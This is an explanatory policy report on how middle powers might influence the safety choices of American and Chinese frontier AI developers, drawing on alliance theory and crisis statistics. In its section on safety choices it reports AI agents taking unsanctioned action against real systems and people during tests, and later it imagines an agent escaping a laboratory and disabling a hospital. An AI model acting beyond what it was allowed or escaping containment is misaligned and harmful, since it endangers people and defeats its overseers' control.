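# How middle powers can influence the safety choices of the leading AI states

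## Who builds frontier AI, who does not, and which safety choices are at stake

Frontier AI means AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of them, which makes those two countries the leading AI states. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American examples, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their nearest Chinese equivalents.

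If a frontier model helps someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, the victims may live anywhere, including in countries that do not build frontier AI. Yet the Canadian or South Korean government does not decide how long a developer tests a model before launch, or how securely the developer stores it until then. These are safety choices, meaning decisions by a developer or its government about how to develop, test, contain, release, disclose or pause frontier AI.

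Observers disagree about whether outsiders can change these safety choices. Vashistha (2026) wrote in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman wrote that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. By contrast, Astralis Foundation holds that some middle powers have already made AI development safer. It took this position in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call offering about $10 million for work on the subject.

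### How concentrated frontier AI is

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power ("compute") is a good first measure of who can do it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the chips end up. As of 27 October 2026, it estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on the same data, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

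Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives an older estimate for the EU of 5% of world capacity.

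Private AI investment is even more concentrated. American companies received about 83% of the world's total in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Britain attracted $5.9 billion, South Korea $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. The report's total for China is misleadingly small because it excludes state money; government funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The report's research chapter also counts "notable" models, which are hand-picked for having advanced the field or drawn wide attention.

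| | United States | China | Everyone else | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 2022 to October 2026 |
| Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $46.4bn | 2025 |
| Notable models (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, France and Canada 1 each | 2025 |

AI talent is spread more widely than chips or capital. Stanford HAI lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain and 31,450 in Canada. The dataset does not cover China, which is a large gap. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* says China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, drawing on the same analysis, says half the researchers presenting at the NeurIPS AI conference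 in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

Advocates of middle-power cooperation prefer to cite a calculation by Abecassis and colleagues that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. That count would include a French researcher at an American company, even though the French government has no say over what that researcher builds.

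### Which countries count as middle powers

A middle power is a state or bloc with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that does not lead frontier AI development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that international relations scholars never settled on a definition, and that writers on AI usually mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The paper defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but whose market, regional influence or rules still affect how companies deploy one.

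On that definition, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile can qualify because they are writing rules that matter. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues borrow from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Abecassis and colleagues use a rival term, "bridge powers", and suggest more ambitiously that these states could pool their resources and build their own frontier models.

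Astralis Foundation lists the usual middle-power candidates: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU as a bloc. Their sources of influence differ. American technology companies do not want to lose the EU market; access to it has already changed how they behave, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips. Japan supplies wafers, chip materials and production equipment, and South Korea supplies the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Britain's strength is testing advanced models, which it does through a government body, the AI Security Institute. Singapore has convened American and Chinese researchers to agree on priorities for safety research.

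The division between leading AI states and middle powers is less clear for capital. The Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are partners in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, which plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Public money from middle powers is smaller. The EU's tender of July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories" offers at most €10 billion in EU and national funding. Brookings compares that with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

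Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by making a benefit or loss depend on it. An asset provides leverage only if its owner is willing to withhold it and the other side believes that. The Brookings study argues against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation. Much of the advice to middle powers has a different goal. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, sets out four strategies for a country to gain control over its own use of AI: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. A country could succeed at any of these without changing American testing practice.

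### Six safety choices and who makes them

Schwab and colleagues observe that a small number of developers make the most consequential decisions about frontier models. One reason governments find it hard to take over, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the companies have the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. How far a government can intervene still depends on the decision.

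- Testing before release is the developer's decision in the first place. It picks the tests and judges whether a bad result should delay the launch. A government can make testing compulsory, and the EU has done so in its AI Act. Nobody else among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped imposes a binding duty of this kind on developers, though their sample leaves out the United States and China.
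- Containment of internal models concerns the period before release, when a model already runs inside the company and in test environments. The developer decides how tightly to seal them. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, so a middle power makes some containment choices itself when it does the testing.
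- Incident disclosure is partly a matter of law. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both set reporting duties for certain serious incidents. Neither requires a company to report near misses, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, and beyond the legal minimum the developer chooses what to reveal.
- Outside audit depends on access. Unless a government compels it, the developer decides whom to let in and what to show them. The general trend is towards secrecy: Stanford HAI found that companies and universities released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the training code, and several of the largest developers no longer publish the size of their models or datasets.
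- Limits on the speed of development are difficult for one company to adopt alone, because its rivals gain ground while it waits. A government can slow every developer under its jurisdiction by law. It can also slow a foreign rival by cutting off supplies, which is one effect of American export controls on chips for China.
- Agreement between rivals can begin with companies, which are free to adopt common practices where competition law allows. Only Washington and Beijing can bind both industries. Astralis Foundation sees a supporting role for middle powers here, as neutral parties that check whether each side keeps its word.

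Companies make most of these choices day to day, but their governments can override them. The US government did so in June 2026, when an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A middle power that wants a different safety choice can therefore try to influence either the company (through market access, testing or contracts) or its government.

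### Allies of Washington, customers of Beijing

Most of the candidates have defence treaties with the United States, including Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Britain and most EU members. Switzerland and Singapore do not. These allies also rely on American chips, cloud services and models. In an unequal alliance, the stronger member is called the patron and the weaker one the junior partner, and this description fits AI fairly well. Even Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. A junior partner worries about abandonment, in which the patron withdraws support or access, and entrapment, in which the patron draws it into a policy that serves the patron's interests and not its own.

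Washington seems to expect loyalty in exchange for access. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the State Department tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is better evidence of Washington's attitude than of its policy. American companies also depend on these allies, since they cannot build their data centres without European, Japanese and Korean suppliers.

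Middle powers usually have no comparable bargain with China. None of the candidates relies on Beijing for its defence, and Japan arms itself partly against China. They therefore have no alliance within which to ask a Chinese developer for more testing. In AI, China mainly offers them cheap technology, including open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Beijing cannot easily take back a file that a user already has, so Chinese AI creates less dependence than a subscription to an American model.

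Countries in between tend to hedge. Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica and also joined the Chinese-led organisation. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls such states "swing countries" and suggests that the rivalry gives them power, though it describes Kazakhstan itself as being in a "very precarious spot". Playing two suppliers against each other can plausibly win investment. It is less clear why it would change how either supplier tests its models, unless the swing country asks for that and is willing to give something up to get it.

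### What counts as influence

A middle power has influenced a safety choice only if the choice would have been different without it. The difference can be in timing or degree, such as when a developer postpones a release by a month or makes a test stricter. A seat at a summit or a well-regarded report gives a country a voice, but it counts as influence here only if a developer or leading government acts differently because of it.

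The test is demanding, as examples from Astralis Foundation show. It cites three as evidence that middle powers have already made AI safer: the EU wrote the first binding rules for frontier companies, Britain created the first AI safety institute and other countries copied it, and Singapore brought researchers together on a shared agenda. These are all actions by middle powers. They may well have changed what developers did too, but that claim needs its own evidence.

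Evidence that a middle power changed a developer's safety choice has to be indirect, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise. Useful evidence includes what the developer had planned beforehand and what the people involved later said about their reasons. A similar case in which the same developer chose differently without the middle power's involvement is stronger evidence. Researchers also have to check whether domestic pressure explains the choice, because American companies answer to American courts, customers, employees and state legislatures.

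A developer in San Francisco that starts reporting dangerous malfunctions soon after European rules begin to require it may be responding to California law instead. California's SB 53 also attaches duties to "critical safety incidents", and if the company built its reporting system to comply with that law, it would have had the same system without any European law. Because the two laws define the harms differently, the kind of incident reported can help tell the causes apart. A report on an incident that only the European rules cover would be much stronger evidence of European influence than a report that California also requires.

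## What alliance theory predicts about a junior partner's leverage

Political scientists have long asked when a strong state changes its plans because a weaker ally objects. Most of their work concerns military alliances, where governments bargain over troops, bases and promises of protection. Researchers disagree about where a junior partner's leverage comes from. Some look at what each side would lose if the partnership failed, and others at the contacts and habits of consultation that grow up between allied governments. In AI, this disagreement bears on whether a middle power should make threats at all.

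### The alliance security dilemma

The best-known theory of bargaining between allies comes from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). In the ordinary security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, and they arm in turn, leaving all of them less safe. Snyder found a similar dilemma within alliances. When one ally gets into a dispute with an adversary, the other must choose whether to support it.

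Support reassures the ally, which makes abandonment less likely. It also gives the ally reason to expect help whatever it does, so the ally may become more stubborn or aggressive and draw its supporter into a conflict (entrapment). Firm support also tends to close off other possible alliances, and it weakens the supporter's bargaining power over the ally.

Withholding support reverses these effects. A state can restrain its ally by threatening to stay out of a fight, but an ally that feels let down may later fail to help the state, or may look for another partner. Neither supporting an ally nor withholding support removes both the risk of being drawn into its fights and the risk of losing its help.

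Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, faced a severe form of this choice. In Snyder's account, Grey realised that the tightening bond between Britain, France and Russia was provoking Germany, but he could do little about it because he feared that the French and Russians would abandon Britain if he conciliated the Germans. A government in this position can try to urge restraint on its ally while warning the adversary. Snyder points out that such messages have to be ambiguous and that either side may misread them. Grey's clear warning to Germany came too late to affect German decisions.

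When allies disagree, leverage goes "to the party that is least dependent on the alliance", a rule of Snyder's that Clarke (2025) quotes in writing about Australia. A weak or ambiguous promise also gives a state more leverage over an ally that still hopes for a firmer one. Before 1914, for example, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so the French government strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. France was the less dependent partner in its relationship with Britain, and it extracted a firmer promise from the British.

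Clarke uses the theory to explain Australia's present difficulties. The ANZUS treaty commits Australia and the United States only to consult when either faces a threat, so Australian governments tried to earn protection by joining American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. In June 2025 the American defence secretary asked Australia to raise military spending to 3.5% of GDP. A senior Pentagon official reportedly pressed Australia and Japan to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan. Clarke argues that the risks of abandonment and entrapment have grown together. In Snyder's account, reducing one risk usually increases the other, but a patron can raise both at once by asking for more while promising less.

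### Why a superpower needs small allies

Canada wins arguments with the United States more often than its military dependence would suggest. Snyder therefore distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A state is directly dependent on an ally if it needs the ally's help to defend itself. It is indirectly dependent if it needs to keep the ally from falling under a rival's control, whether or not the ally could help it. The stronger partner is normally less directly dependent than the weaker one, but more indirectly dependent. During the Cold War, West European countries relied on American forces for their defence. The United States did not rely on them in the same way, but it had a strategic interest in keeping Western Europe out of Soviet control.

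Indirect dependence makes a patron reluctant to drop an ally. It gives the ally less influence over the patron's other behaviour, because the patron already has its own reasons for protecting the ally. To gain leverage, the ally must convincingly suggest that it might drift towards the rival. A country that fears the rival more than it resents the patron cannot do this. Japan, for example, could hardly persuade American officials that it would switch to Chinese AI if American developers did not test their models more thoroughly.

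In AI, the patron also depends directly on some of its junior partners. American developers need chips made with Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. A middle power that supplies an input like this can withhold it without changing sides, and few of America's Cold War allies had anything comparable.

Snyder also thought the dilemma is milder in a world with two great powers than in one with several. Before 1914, European states could change partners and needed one another's armies, so they had good reason to fear both abandonment and entrapment. Cold War alliances were more rigid. West Europeans had no realistic alternative ally, and the American interest in containing the Soviet Union made abandonment unlikely. Allies could therefore quarrel in relative safety, which Snyder gives as a major reason conflict within NATO persisted. The superpowers could also conciliate each other without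 worrying much about their allies' reactions.

Frontier AI has two leading states, so it resembles the Cold War more than the Europe of 1914. On Snyder's reasoning, middle powers could then criticise American safety practices at modest risk, but they would have little influence because the American government could ignore them at modest risk. Criticism may be riskier than this suggests, because the American interest in defending an ally may not extend to giving it access to AI. The United States could go on defending South Korea for strategic reasons while refusing it a particular model.

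The theory's historical base is also rather narrow. Snyder (1997), in *Alliance politics*, examined twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. The main cases involve Austria, Germany, Russia and France, which were all great powers. The gap in power between any two of them was small compared with the gap between the United States and Canada.

### Bargaining, lobbying and bonding

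Robert Keohane's essay *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) is the classic account of how weaker partners get their way in Washington. It describes allies that bargained with the American government state to state, but also worked around its diplomats. They cultivated agencies that had their own reasons to value them, such as a military service that wanted to keep a base, and appealed to sympathetic groups in American politics.

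Keohane looked at these tactics from the American side. Fifty years later James, in *Influencing the United States*, took the junior ally's point of view and sorted the tactics into bargaining, lobbying and bonding. Lobbying can be direct, indirect or through a diaspora, meaning emigrants and their descendants in the patron's country. Bonding means building political or institutional ties close enough that the patron listens. James weighs each tactic's benefits and drawbacks, and asks whether influence over the United States is worth what junior allies give up for it.

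All three have counterparts in AI. A government could bargain by making permission for an American data centre conditional on a testing commitment. It could lobby by having its diplomats brief congressional staff on a safety bill, and bond by having its model testers work alongside American ones for years.

American politics is unusually open to lobbying. Lawfare's *America's Ally Problem* lists diasporas, Congress, think tanks, propaganda and money among the routes that allies use, and calls Israel the master of the technique. The Senate passed a bill with aid for Israel by 79 votes to 18 in April 2024, during protests across America over the war in Gaza. But success in winning aid may be weak evidence that an ally could win a testing rule, because such a rule would restrict the patron's own industry.

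The same caution applies to *Arms for influence?*, a study of American arms sales. It finds that junior partners often constrain their patrons and are particularly good at getting extra resources from them. It attributes this to "loyalty coercion", in which the weaker side relies more on rhetoric and symbolic moves than on material strength. For instance, an ally might present a patron's refusal as a betrayal.

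Domestic opposition to cooperation also generally increases a state's bargaining power, according to Kim's research on negotiations within military alliances. A South Korean president could use this if the National Assembly were known to oppose any data-centre deal without safety terms. However, Kim finds that opposition to the leader personally has no uniform effect.

### Influence without threats

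Risse-Kappen's theory, set out in *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), gives bargaining power a much smaller role. He argues that West European and Canadian governments affected American decisions in the Korean War, the nuclear test ban talks and the Cuban missile crisis. Throughout those years, the United States had undisputed economic and military supremacy in the alliance. If influence depended only on material strength, the allies should have had very little.

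Risse-Kappen identifies three mechanisms:

- Democratic allies follow norms of timely consultation. A government that hears about a plan early can still change it, while one that hears afterwards can only complain.
- Governments use domestic pressure for leverage in talks with their allies, as in Kim's account.
- Officials and private groups form coalitions across borders. A ministry in London may agree with an agency in Washington against other parts of both governments, and the two can help each other win.

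Keohane and Risse-Kappen describe allies using some of the same contacts, but they differ on why the contacts work. Risse-Kappen argues that democracies form a community whose members take one another's views seriously, and that a government that threatens its partner could damage the relationship that gives it influence. Snyder's view implies that an ally that never threatens to withhold anything has given up its main source of bargaining power.

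The influence Risse-Kappen describes is hard to prove. A cross-border coalition succeeds by helping a faction that already exists in the patron's country, and that faction might have won without help. The theory also covers only democracies, so it doesn't show how middle powers could similarly influence the Chinese government.

### Who pays for safety, and what the patron gets in return

Even if middle powers have leverage, each may prefer to let others use theirs. Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains this by treating defence as a collective good, meaning that people who did not pay for it cannot be kept from benefiting, that supplying one more user costs little or nothing, or both.

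In the model, two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same defence costs. On its own, each would buy defence until another unit was worth no more than it cost. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it would buy more. Once the two form an alliance, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought for itself, so it stops paying and Big Atlantis provides everything. The split is less extreme when the model accounts for how defence spending reduces each country's remaining income. But the larger country still pays more than its share, and together they buy less defence than would be best for them.

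NATO figures for 1964 loosely fit this prediction. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the fourteen members that Olson and Zeckhauser list, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence is 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main exception is Portugal, then fighting colonial wars in Africa, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

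Free riding is not inevitable. Olson and Zeckhauser expect it to fade in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, and they note that Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength was growing. In Niou and Zeigler's model, from *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies that are also rivals free ride less, and instability within the alliance reverses the usual result by making weaker allies commit a higher proportion of their resources than stronger ones.

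Safer AI has both properties of a collective good. If Dutch pressure led an American developer to contain its models better, Brazil would also be safer without having applied any pressure. Middle powers can therefore apply too little pressure in total even when they all want the same thing. The Big Atlantis example also suggests that the United States has the strongest reason to pay for safety itself, because it has more people and property at risk than any of its allies. If it does, the middle powers get safer AI without having influenced American choices.

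A patron that pays more than its share may be buying influence over its allies and cooperation from them. Blankenship (2023), in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, argues that when the United States decides how hard to press allies over defence spending, it balances conserving its own resources against keeping its influence over them. Blankenship (2024), in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, describes an exchange in which the United States provides protection and allies host American bases, join sanctions and support the dollar.

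An ally that can defend itself needs this exchange less. France had nuclear weapons, strong conventional forces and a safe distance from the Soviet bloc. In the 1960s it left NATO's military command and pressured the dollar by converting large reserves into gold. South Korea was weaker, and when it started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, American officials curbed it with threats, assurances and pressure on foreign suppliers.

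American officials have called for European self-reliance since the 1950s but have wavered when Europeans made concrete proposals. In 2000 Defense Secretary William Cohen warned that an EU caucus within the alliance could make NATO "a relic of the past". By analogy, the American government would probably want its allies to use American AI, even if that had some disadvantages for the United States, and would probably be unenthusiastic about a frontier AI project run by middle powers.

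Independence made it easier for France to refuse American requests, which is different from changing American policy. Similarly, a middle power that built its own frontier model would be harder to coerce, but that alone would give American developers no reason to test their own models differently.

Pressure on an ally seems to work best when it comes with a promise. *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma in U.S. Alliances* (Blankenship, 2024) recommends "conditional pressure", in which the patron promises protection if the ally contributes more and threatens to limit its commitment if the ally doesn't. In the 1970s, President Nixon assured European governments that he was committed to NATO but warned that Congress might force him to withdraw troops, and they raised their defence spending. Criticism without such a threat tends to be ineffective. A junior partner could use the same method, but it usually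 has less to withdraw and more to fear from retaliation.

### A worked example

The following figures, in billions of dollars, are invented to illustrate how these forces interact. An ally is the only supplier of a component that the patron's AI industry needs. The ally threatens to stop exports for a year unless the patron requires outside testing of frontier models before release.

The testing rule would cost the patron 10, and a year without the component would cost it 40. The patron does not know whether the ally is serious. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the ally's going through with the threat, it gives way when

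*p* × 40 > 10,

that is, when *p* is above 25%.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the ally. It would lose 6 in profits from a year without exports and another 3 from the patron's retaliation, perhaps a restriction on model access. The testing rule is worth 7 to the ally, so it would lose 9 to gain 7 even if the patron were certain to adopt the rule afterwards. A patron that knows these figures will conclude that the ally is bluffing. The threat therefore fails, even though the patron would lose four times as much from the export cutoff as from adopting the rule.

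The threat would become credible if the ally depended less on the patron. With good models of its own and no harm from retaliation, the ally would lose 6 and gain 7 by stopping exports. Self-reliance can therefore add to a country's influence if the country also controls something that the patron needs.

Substitutes reduce the patron's loss when an ally withholds the component. Suppose that three allies each supply a third of it, and that the others can replace 80% of whatever one of them withholds. If one ally stops exporting, the patron loses only about 7% of its supply. If the harm is proportional to the lost supply, it comes to 2.7, and the patron will not adopt a rule that leaves it 10 worse off to avoid that.

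If all three allies act together, the patron again stands to lose 40. Each ally would lose 5 (2 in profits and 3 through retaliation) and gain 7 from the rule. The joint threat is now both large enough and worth carrying out.

| | Sole supplier | One of three suppliers | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron's loss if exports stop | 40 | 2.7 | 40 |
| Patron's cost of the testing rule | 10 | 10 | 10 |
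| Cost to each ally that stops exporting | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the rule to each ally | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Result | Not credible | Too small | Works if all three hold together |

But each member has a reason to defect. A defector keeps its own sales, escapes retaliation and wins 80% of the other two members' orders, which adds 3.2 in profits. Staying would leave it only 2 better off. Its defection also cuts the patron's loss to about 5.3, so the patron refuses the rule. The patron could offer the defector favours worth up to 4.7 and still lose no more than it would have under the rule. To prevent defection, the coalition would need to compensate its members or penalise defectors by enough to make staying at least as attractive as leaving.

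An ally can also try to reduce what the patron would lose by adopting the rule. If many American voters and companies already want more testing, the patron's net loss may be 2 instead of 10. One of the three suppliers could then change the decision alone by threatening a loss of 2.7, if the patron thought it at least 75% likely to act. Lobbying and coalitions across borders help most in reducing the patron's net loss from the rule.

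### Where AI fits the theory badly

In AI, abandonment would mean that a country loses access to American technology, as happened under the order of June 2026. Entrapment might mean joining export controls that make its firms lose their Chinese customers, or weakening its safety rules to help the American side keep its lead.

Snyder used "abandonment" narrowly, to mean an ally breaking a specific obligation under the alliance. No alliance treaty promises Japan or Canada access to frontier models. Their businesses have contracts with American companies, but an export order can override them. The American government can therefore cut off an ally's access without breaking a promise, and probably with less damage to its reputation than if it left the ally undefended. This kind of cut-off is likely to be more common than abandonment in defence.

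Another difficulty is that companies make most of the safety choices, whereas in a military alliance the patron's government commands the forces the ally wants help from. A company's interests may be quite different from its government's, so one with large European revenues might accept a rule that its government would have refused. But the government might take the company's side and retaliate, which would put the ally back in a dispute with its patron.

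The source of the danger is the hardest part of alliance theory to apply to frontier AI. Military allies fear a common adversary, and a country that loses its patron faces that adversary alone. With frontier AI, part of the danger comes from the patron's own industry, and a country that leaves the partnership is still exposed to it. An AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory could disable a hospital in Switzerland whether or not the Swiss buy American AI. A threat to walk away is therefore weak, because the country would lose the benefits of the partnership without escaping the risk. This exposure gives middle powers a strong motive to seek influence but no means of gaining it.

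### Five predictions

The theories lead to predictions that the record on AI could contradict:

1. On Snyder's account, concessions go to countries that control something the United States or its companies cannot quickly replace, and they shrink as substitutes appear. Repeated concessions to countries with no such asset would favour Risse-Kappen.
2. Middle powers succeed more often with safety choices that cost the patron little, such as access for outside testers, than with expensive ones, such as slower development.
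3. After a cut-off or the threat of one, the countries most dependent on American models mainly try to restore access or find alternatives. Those with less to lose are more willing to demand safer practices.
4. If Risse-Kappen is right, influence follows early consultation and shared work with American officials or company staff, often with no threat anywhere in the record. The middle power's proposal should predate the American decision and appear in it in recognisable form.
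5. Coalitions of middle powers issue joint statements easily but lose members when the patron offers one of them a separate deal. They last longer if the members share the losses or can punish defection.

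## Statistical studies: do allies restrain each other, and how common is entrapment?

Snyder relied on a few European great powers, but later researchers compiled datasets covering hundreds of crises around the world. They use these to look for restraint, meaning an ally's success in stopping its partner from doing something it would otherwise have done. In most of the cases they have found, a strong state restrained a weak one during a military crisis, whereas a middle power that wants safer American AI has to restrain a stronger partner.

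### When a country takes its ally's advice

*To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) models a dispute involving a challenger, a target and the target's ally. The challenger makes a demand, the ally can recommend a settlement, and the target then concedes or resists. In the model, the alliance affects both how much the challenger demands and how the target responds. If the target values the alliance highly, the ally's recommendation can lead it to concede without further escalation.

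A simplified version, not the paper's own equations, shows when the advice matters. Suppose that conceding would cost the target *c* and resisting would cost it *r* on average, counting the risk of war. Ignoring the ally's advice would cost it a further *a* through damage to the alliance. Without any advice, the target concedes if *c* < *r*. If the ally recommends a settlement, the target concedes if

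*c* < *r* + *a*.

The advice therefore changes the decision only when *c* lies between *r* and *r* + *a*. If the target loses 10 by conceding and 7 by resisting, it will ignore an ally whose displeasure adds 2 to the loss from resisting and listen to one whose displeasure adds 4.

The size of *a* depends partly on how much the target values the alliance, but the target must also believe that ignoring the advice would damage the alliance. This is hard for a middle power to achieve. The American government, for example, may expect its alliance with Japan to survive a disagreement over AI testing.

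Fang and colleagues tested their argument on records of militarised disputes between states and found support for it. They concluded that allies can both deter challengers and restrain partners. However, according to Hwang's *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (2025), their test did not isolate what a strong ally adds beyond having any ally at all. Many militarised disputes also never become crises in which the other side has to respond.

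### How large the effect is

Hwang took up both problems, using a dataset of how states responded to international crises since 1918 to test whether weaker states allied with a major power respond militarily less often. Hwang counts a response as military if the state relied mainly on force, including threats and displays of force, and as non-military if it relied on something else, such as negotiation or mediation.

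Hwang's estimate of the effect of having a major-power ally depends on the method. In a simple regression on 792 responses, states with a defence pact were less likely to respond militarily, but having a major power as the ally made no further statistically significant difference. Hwang then used a selection model, which first estimates which pairs of states get into a crisis and then adjusts the estimate of how they respond. It covers 169,916 yearly observations of pairs of states, 651 of which include a crisis. In this model, a major-power ally does have an additional effect. The predicted probability of a military response is 56% for a state with no defence pact, 50% for one with pacts only with lesser powers, and 40% for one with a major-power ally. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 51%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

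Hwang also compared three periods, looking only at states with a defence pact. A negative number means a major-power ally made a military response less likely.

| Period | Crisis observations | Estimated effect (probit coefficient) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1945 | 88 | −0.170 | 0.405 |
| 1946–1990 | 277 | −0.367 | 0.181 |
| 1991–2011 | 63 | +0.291 | 0.421 |

Only the Cold War estimate is statistically significant. Hwang infers that major powers could best restrain their allies when the world had two blocs and weak states had no other patron to turn to, and suggests that the effect may return as the US-China rivalry intensifies. This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. The last period has only 63 observations, and the difference between its estimate and the Cold War one could be due to chance. If Hwang is right, a world divided between American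 and Chinese AI would give Washington more control over its allies, when middle powers want it to have less.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because the data show whether a state had a major-power ally but not whether that ally asked it to hold back. Some of these requests are documented. In November 2010, after North Korea fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong Island, South Korea prepared a large retaliation, and American officials talked it into a milder response. In other crises, the major power may have frightened the adversary into stopping or handled the military response itself. Either would lower the weaker state's rate of military responses even if its ally did nothing to restrain it.

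### When allies embolden each other

Alliances may also embolden a partner, as Snyder warned. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, start from the problem of moral hazard, where allies take more risks because they do not bear the full consequences of actions that can lead to war. Unusually, this risk-taking can improve security in their model, because a bolder ally may deter attacks.

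Some statistical evidence suggests that alliances can embolden their members. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* (2025) examined bilateral defence alliances formed after the Second World War and unexpectedly found that deeper ones, with more precise terms and closer military integration, were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. Close allies may take more risks, or states that expect a war may seek closer alliances, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

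Moral hazard describes frontier AI fairly well, since a developer that takes a risk with an unsafe model does not bear most of the harm abroad. A Dutch or Korean supplier that supports American developers unconditionally may make it easier for them to take risks. Unconditional support for a military ally can also deter an adversary, but that benefit does not carry over to accidents, where there is no adversary to deter.

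### Is entrapment rare?

Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011) and Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), two well-known studies, conclude that entrapment is rare for the United States. Kim argues that strong states can prevent entrapment and can refuse to be drawn in when it threatens. For example, a strong state can word its promises vaguely, which leaves it free to decide what it owes.

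This finding is about small allies dragging a superpower into their wars, so it offers limited reassurance to a middle power. The weaker partner has fewer ways to avoid entrapment. Kim noted that such a partner has little control over its ally but still faces the consequences of what the ally does. Japan feared this in the late 1950s, when it hosted American bases.

Peh, Park and Paik (2026) studied this weaker side in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*. They agree that entrapment is rare but argue that this may be because states work to prevent it. If so, its rarity does not mean that the risk was low to begin with.

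This is a case study, not a statistical one. It follows South Korea through three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme (1993–94, the early 2000s and 2017–18), when American leaders were considering force and South Korea would have suffered much of the retaliation. The study finds that in each crisis South Korean governments consulted Washington, sought support from other countries, and offered North Korea inducements to negotiate. It leaves out threats to quit the alliance, which it considers almost impossible for an ally this dependent.

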